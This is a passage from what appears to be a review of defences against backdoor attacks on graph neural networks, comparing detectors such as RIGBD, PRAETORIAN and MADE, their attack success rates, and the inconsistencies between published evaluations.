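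Against UGBA, the detector found every trigger node at test time on all six graphs, with a precision of at least 99.99%. Precision would be lower in practice, because triggers would be rarer than in these tests, which attached them to half of the test nodes. Prune's precision against SBA on Cora, for example, was 0.86% on the training graph, which had fewer triggers, and 14% at test time.

A few false alarms in the training graph seem to do little harm. On PubMed with 20 DPGBA triggers, SimGuard's search also flagged about four clean nodes, but at test time the detector found 99.8% of the triggers with 100% precision. Triggers that the search misses should also matter little if they resemble those it finds. But a detector trained on one kind of trigger could miss a very different kind introduced later.

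Zhang and colleagues considered a trigger detector for RIGBD but rejected it because it would have to consider how several trigger nodes interact, and because running it on every new graph would add computation. SimGuard's results weaken the first objection for current attacks, whose trigger nodes are similar enough to recognise individually. The second objection still holds, although a trained detector takes much less computation than a new search.

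### Limiting triggers without a firm list

A defender can also weaken triggers without deciding which nodes carry them. The simplest way is to delete many edges at random during training and prediction, as in randomised smoothing. When Zhang and colleagues deleted 80% of edges, DPGBA's ASR fell from 97.7% to 35.8% on Cora, from 98.6% to 27.1% on PubMed and from 95.6% to 23.4% on OGB-arxiv. Clean accuracy fell by 17 points on Cora and 11 on OGB-arxiv but hardly changed on PubMed.

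A trigger edge has a 20% chance of surviving in each altered copy, so a majority vote over many copies should stop most attacks that rely on one edge. The remaining attack success rate is closer to what a single copy would give, which suggests that the test used few copies or that the votes were not independent.

Lin and colleagues' defence for whole graphs, MADE, combines a rough list of suspect graphs with a mask that reduces the influence of individual edges. They use a mask because a poisoned graph also contains useful, clean structure. When they trained a model to unlearn entire suspect graphs from PROTEINS, accuracy fell by more than 15% by the time the triggers stopped working.

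The mask relies on trigger nodes' features varying mainly in a few directions, while clean nodes' features vary more evenly. MADE learns a projection that can discard the triggers' main directions, then scores each node by how similar its projected features $z_i$ are to those of its neighbours. Edges between nodes that score in the top 90% keep their full weight. Every other edge gets the weight $\cos(z_i,z_j)$, so an edge with a similarity of 0.1 passes on a tenth of its usual message.

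MADE applies different losses to suspect and presumed clean graphs:

$$L_{\text{suspect}}=p_y,\qquad L_{\text{clean}}=\ell+\lambda\,\lVert f(A,X,m)-f(A,X)\rVert_2 .$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the listed label and $m$ is the mask. The last term, with $\lambda=5$, penalizes changes the mask makes to predictions on clean graphs. Unlike $\ln p_y$, the penalty $p_y$ cannot fall below zero, and its effect on training weakens as the label becomes improbable. This should limit the damage from false alarms, although the paper does not compare the two penalties directly.

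The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy under the GTA attack, averaged over three types of GNN. ABL, the image defence, unlearns the samples it isolates.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.9 / 96.4% | 33.0 / 90.1% | 2.7 / 93.9% |
| PROTEINS | 100 / 68.4% | 46.4 / 48.6% | 0 / 71.8% |
| PROTEINS_full | 98.3 / 71.6% | 40.5 / 50.7% | 0 / 69.5% |
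| ENZYMES | 100 / 35.6% | 26.7 / 16.7% | 0 / 39.6% |

ABL's accuracy on ENZYMES is no better than always choosing one of the six classes. MADE is far better on all four datasets, and it also removed GTA's triggers from AIDS at contamination rates from 5% to 20%. Random edge deletion failed in these tests, leaving an average ASR of at least 98%. The comparison again uses only GTA, and a trigger that fitted its surroundings better could receive a high score and keep its full influence.

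For node classification, MADE builds its masks from the suspected nodes instead of learning them. Against UGBA, it reduced the average ASR to 3.3% or less on four graphs, but its effect on clean accuracy depended heavily on the model. On Cora, clean accuracy rose by two points with a GCN but fell from 79.3% to 64.9% with GraphSAGE, another common type of GNN. On PubMed, it fell by ten points with the GCN and rose by one with GraphSAGE.

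## How far the reported results can be relied on

Published attack success rates (ASR) for the same defence can differ between papers by almost the full range from 0 to 100%. Three papers tested Prune, OD and RIGBD against the same three attacks on the same four graphs. Zhang and colleagues proposed RIGBD, Yang and colleagues proposed PRAETORIAN, and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* introduced CoGBD, so each team had an interest in its own defence doing well. The table lists the ASRs from the three papers in that order, as percentages rounded to whole numbers. In all three papers, triggers had at most three nodes, and every attack succeeded on at least 75% of nodes when there was no defence.

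| Defence and attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of poisoned nodes* | *40 / 10 / 40* | *160 / 40 / 160* | *160 / 160 / 160* | *565 / 565 / 565* |
| Prune, GTA | 18 / 58 / 21 | 28 / 74 / 22 | 13 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Prune, UGBA | 99 / 94 / 97 | 93 / 92 / 100 | 91 / 100 / 99 | 93 / 99 / 93 |
| Prune, DPGBA | 92 / 92 / 21 | 89 / 93 / 41 | 89 / 91 / 92 | 90 / 91 / 0 |
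| OD, GTA | 0 / 98 / 60 | 0 / 95 / 40 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| OD, UGBA | 0 / 57 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 23 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 0 |
| OD, DPGBA | 94 / 94 / 94 | 91 / 93 / 100 | 90 / 90 / 99 | 93 / 94 / 97 |
| RIGBD, GTA | 0 / 58 / 10 | 0 / 78 / 2 | 0 / 45 / 0 | 0 / 95 / 0 |
| RIGBD, UGBA | 0 / 93 / 13 | 0 / 95 / 12 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RIGBD, DPGBA | 0 / 75 / 12 | 0 / 96 / 2 | 0 / 86 / 10 | 0 / 61 / 0 |

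In all three papers, Prune never stopped UGBA and OD never stopped DPGBA, but OD stopped GTA and UGBA on the two large graphs, and Prune stopped GTA on OGB-arxiv. The agreement on Prune is a little weaker than it looks, because the figures from Zhang and colleagues probably come from an older paper.

### Why RIGBD's results differ

RIGBD's average ASR over these twelve cases was below 0.1% in its own paper, 5% in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* and 65% in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

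The number of poisoned nodes may explain part of this gap. On Cora and PubMed, Yang and colleagues poisoned a quarter as many nodes as the other two teams. In a separate test with UGBA, they reduced the number of poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, and the ASR under RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. Because they changed both settings at once, the test does not show which one mattered.

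All three teams poisoned the same number of nodes on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but their results differ. Yang and colleagues attribute RIGBD's failures to redundant edges. These could protect DPGBA's triggers, although RIGBD's usual 20 rounds should disconnect most triggers with three edges. Redundant edges cannot explain the results for GTA on OGB-arxiv, where the gap is largest, because Yang and colleagues describe GTA as using a single trigger node for each poisoned node on that dataset.

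The remaining possible explanation for the conflicting results is that the teams tuned or programmed the attacks and RIGBD differently. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* supports the original results, since a different team obtained low attack success rates with the same numbers of poisoned nodes. But a defender cannot count on RIGBD's near-zero figures until someone finds out why it failed in the other experiments.

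### Filtering at test time

The gap for OD more likely arises because Zhang and Dai, who proposed OD, filtered test nodes as well as the training graph. Yang and colleagues ran OD and Prune only during training, so triggers that fool even a clean model could still work in their tests. Both studies used the same numbers of poisoned nodes and the same trigger size, and Zhang and Dai reported an ASR of zero for GTA and UGBA on all four graphs.

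This difference matters most on Cora and PubMed. On the two large graphs, OD stopped GTA even when it ran only during training. Yang and colleagues also tuned their attacks for strength, so test-time filtering may not explain the whole gap. The intermediate figures in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* probably result from OD's fixed 3% cutoff instead.

### Tuning the rival defences

Yang and colleagues tuned the rival defences on validation data, without using any information about the test triggers, and describe this as favourable to the rivals. This tuning is realistic, because a real defender has no known triggers to test with. But if they chose settings only by accuracy on clean data, they did not account for how well each setting removed backdoors, and may have chosen settings that were too weak.

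The results do not fit that explanation neatly either. Under GTA on OGB-arxiv, OD and Prune lowered clean accuracy from 62.7% to about 39% in these experiments, but *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports 66% or more with both defences. A search for the best validation accuracy should have avoided a 24-point loss, so the two teams must have run something substantially different under the same names.

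### Prune against DPGBA

The evidence on whether Prune works against DPGBA is evenly divided. Yang and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, report that Prune fails on Cora and OGB-arxiv. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* and *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* report that it largely works on both datasets. Neither trigger size nor the number of poisoned nodes can explain why the results on OGB-arxiv differ among the three papers in the table.

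The triggers may have differed between papers. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, DPGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv had an average similarity to their neighbourhood of only 0.09. Prune's usual cutoff is 0.8, so it should remove them easily. Another team's version of the attack may have produced triggers more similar to their neighbours. However, Prune failed on Flickr in the same paper, where the triggers had an average similarity of −0.10, so low similarity alone does not explain when Prune works.

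The results reported for GNNGuard are just as inconsistent. On PubMed, UGBA's attack success rate (ASR) against it was 99% in the RIGBD paper but 5–20% in three others. On Flickr, the ASR was 97–98% in two papers and 0% in another.

### Two averages in PRAETORIAN's paper

The abstract of PRAETORIAN's paper gives the average ASR under rival defences as over 20%, while the introduction gives at least 35%. The results table supports the introduction, with averages of 35.1% for GNNGuard, 53.2% for OD, 55.4% for RIGBD and 62.3% for Prune. Each average matches the sixteen results behind it. The abstract's figure is technically true, but it makes the rival defences look more effective than the data show, and may be left over from an earlier draft.

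The ASR also varied widely between cases and was rarely close to the averages of about 35% for GNNGuard and 55% for RIGBD. GNNGuard, the best rival on average, left an ASR of 1% in one case and 98% in another. RIGBD reduced it to zero in three of the sixteen cases and left it above 50% in ten.

### What a sound test requires

The same faults affect research on backdoors in general. In their review of 183 defences, Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never tested against attackers who knew the defence and rarely reported running time or memory use. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images, but only about 20% on the more demanding ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments and found that good results on easy datasets often did not carry over to harder ones. About 80% of the papers came with code,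 so other researchers could at least check most of the claims.

Tests on a fixed set of existing attacks show only that a defence detects those attacks, not that it would detect one designed by an attacker who knows the defence. PRAETORIAN, DShield, SimGuard and the explanation-based detector for whole graphs were tested against attacks designed to evade them. RIGBD's paper used triggers with two edges, which were a weaker test. CoGBD and MAD were tested only against existing attacks.

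A defense's results are more reliable when its tests include attacks that did not shape its design. RIGBD did well in its own paper against the three attacks its designers had studied, but *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that it failed against a feature trigger. DShield has the broadest tests of node classification, with twelve existing attacks. CoGBD's good results against SPEAR are weaker evidence that it generalizes, because its designers started from SPEAR's effect on node features. PRAETORIAN's tests cover nine attacks, none of which is a pure feature trigger.

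Most defenders will probably run a defence on clean graphs, which contain no triggers. There are published results on clean graphs for RIGBD, CoGBD, LoSplit, OD and Prune. Yang and colleagues do not measure how often PRAETORIAN's safeguard against false alarms fails on these graphs.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can come from good detection or from training that compensates for bad detection. Recall also needs to be reported with precision, as a variant of PRAETORIAN shows. On PubMed, the variant flagged a fixed 1% of nodes as triggers and treated their neighbours as poisoned. It found 97% of the poisoned nodes, but only 19% of the nodes it treated as poisoned really were, and the ASR was 66%. With the normal selection rule, recall fell to 92%, but precision was 95% and the ASR was 1%.

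RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and SimGuard have published figures for both recall and precision, but CoGBD's paper reports only recall. With its default 3% cutoff on OGB-arxiv, CoGBD flags about 4,100 nodes, but the training graph has only 2,260 poisoned and trigger nodes, so its precision there cannot exceed 55%.

Running times have been published for RIGBD's edge deletion, DShield and PRAETORIAN, but they need careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues report that computing PRAETORIAN's scores on OGB-arxiv takes 26 minutes, and they describe a faster version that takes 5% of the original time. It is unclear which version took 26 minutes. If it was the original, the faster version takes little more than a minute; otherwise, the original takes almost nine hours. Memory use is clearer. It rises from 0.8 GB on Cora to 10.7 GB on OGB-arxiv, which a single graphics card can handle.

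PRAETORIAN provides good evidence on informed attackers, detection rates and running time, but lacks results on clean graphs and feature triggers. RIGBD reports results on clean graphs, detection and running time, but little on informed attackers.

A neutral comparison would help settle these disagreements, but it is unclear whether one exists for graph defences. Abad and colleagues experimented only with images, and each of the three papers in the table promotes its own team's defence, which did best overall in that paper's results.

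### Prompt-based learning

Defences designed for supervised training may not work with other training methods. Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, tested Prune, OD and RIGBD under supervised learning, contrastive learning and prompt learning. In contrastive learning, the model first learns from altered copies of a graph without labels, while in prompt learning the defender keeps a pre-trained GNN fixed and trains small additions to its input.

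The table shows the reported results averaged over four graphs: Cora, PubMed, OGB-arxiv and a Facebook network. Each figure is an attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, that combines the three ways of training. The average expected by chance is about 19%.

| Attack | No defence | Prune | OD | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 46 | 30 | 33 | 22 |
| UGBA | 67 | 63 | 61 | 37 |
| DPGBA | 58 | 59 | 59 | 42 |
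| Liu and Li's attack | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

Prune and OD had no effect on the new attack, whose triggers resemble ordinary parts of the graph, and RIGBD had very little. RIGBD was the most effective of the three against each older attack, but much less effective than its own paper reported.

The older attacks were already weak in these tests because they often fail when the defender trains the model differently from the attacker. On PubMed, UGBA succeeded on 38% of nodes with one prompt-based model, where chance would give 33%. That model also classified only 43% of nodes correctly without an attack. The low averages for older attacks are therefore partly due to failed attacks rather than successful defences. High ASRs on such inaccurate models are also weaker evidence about well-trained ones. Liu and Li did not test PRAETORIAN, CoGBD or DShield, so it is unknown whether those defences would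 do better.

### Continual learning

OD and RIGBD also barely weakened the attack that Li and colleagues designed for models that learn tasks one after another. Without a defence, the attack also persisted on Reddit and OGB-arxiv, which are larger than CoraFull. The final ASR on these graphs was 95–99.9% when the model had to choose among all the classes it had learned, and clean accuracy was at most 1.7 points below that of an unpoisoned model. The attacker also controlled training during the first task, so these results overstate the danger from poisoned data alone.

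### Feature triggers and clean labels

In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, the feature trigger SPEAR, which largely evades OD and RIGBD, also evaded Prune, with an attack success rate of 95% or higher on all four graphs. GNNGuard did somewhat better on three graphs, where the attack success rate was 45–70%, but on OGB-arxiv the rate was still 98%. CoGBD, LoSplit and DShield have all done well against feature triggers, but none of these studies compared them directly.

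There is less evidence on clean-label attacks. OD and MAD, DShield, and PRAETORIAN were tested against different attacks, so the results cannot be used to rank the defences. Yang and colleagues wanted to test two attacks designed from the start for clean labels, but they found no public code, so they built their own clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA. They tested only PRAETORIAN against these versions, so the tests do not show how the other defences would perform.

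### What the standard graphs leave untested

Small test sets make it hard to detect small differences between defences. On Cora, the usual split leaves about 270 nodes for measuring clean accuracy. For a model that is 83% accurate, this gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points in one run, or 2 points over five runs with independent splits. A one-point difference on Cora is therefore poor evidence that one defence preserves accuracy better than another. OGB-arxiv has about 17,000 nodes for measuring clean accuracy, so its margin in one run is only 0.7 points. Detection rates are even coarser than accuracy on Cora, because with ten poisoned nodes, each one missed lowers recall by ten points.

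The largest of the four standard graphs, OGB-arxiv, is also much smaller than some payment and social networks, which can have many millions of nodes. At the speed published for OGB-arxiv, computing PRAETORIAN's scores for ten million nodes would take about a day, and an autoencoder that rebuilds every pair of nodes would be infeasible.

Three of the four graphs are citation networks, and none contains transactions or user accounts, although researchers often justify this work with examples of fraud and fake accounts. Citation networks have no dishonest participants apart from the simulated attacker. In a real payment network, a defence would have to distinguish triggers from ordinary fraud, which can also involve repeated patterns and unusual connections. All four graphs have only one type of node, and defences that work on them can fail on heterogeneous graphs.

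The usual tests also use new nodes drawn at random from the same graph, so these nodes resemble the training nodes. Real networks change over time as new products, users and topics appear. A cutoff chosen on last year's data could flag many legitimate new nodes, and these tests would not reveal the problem.
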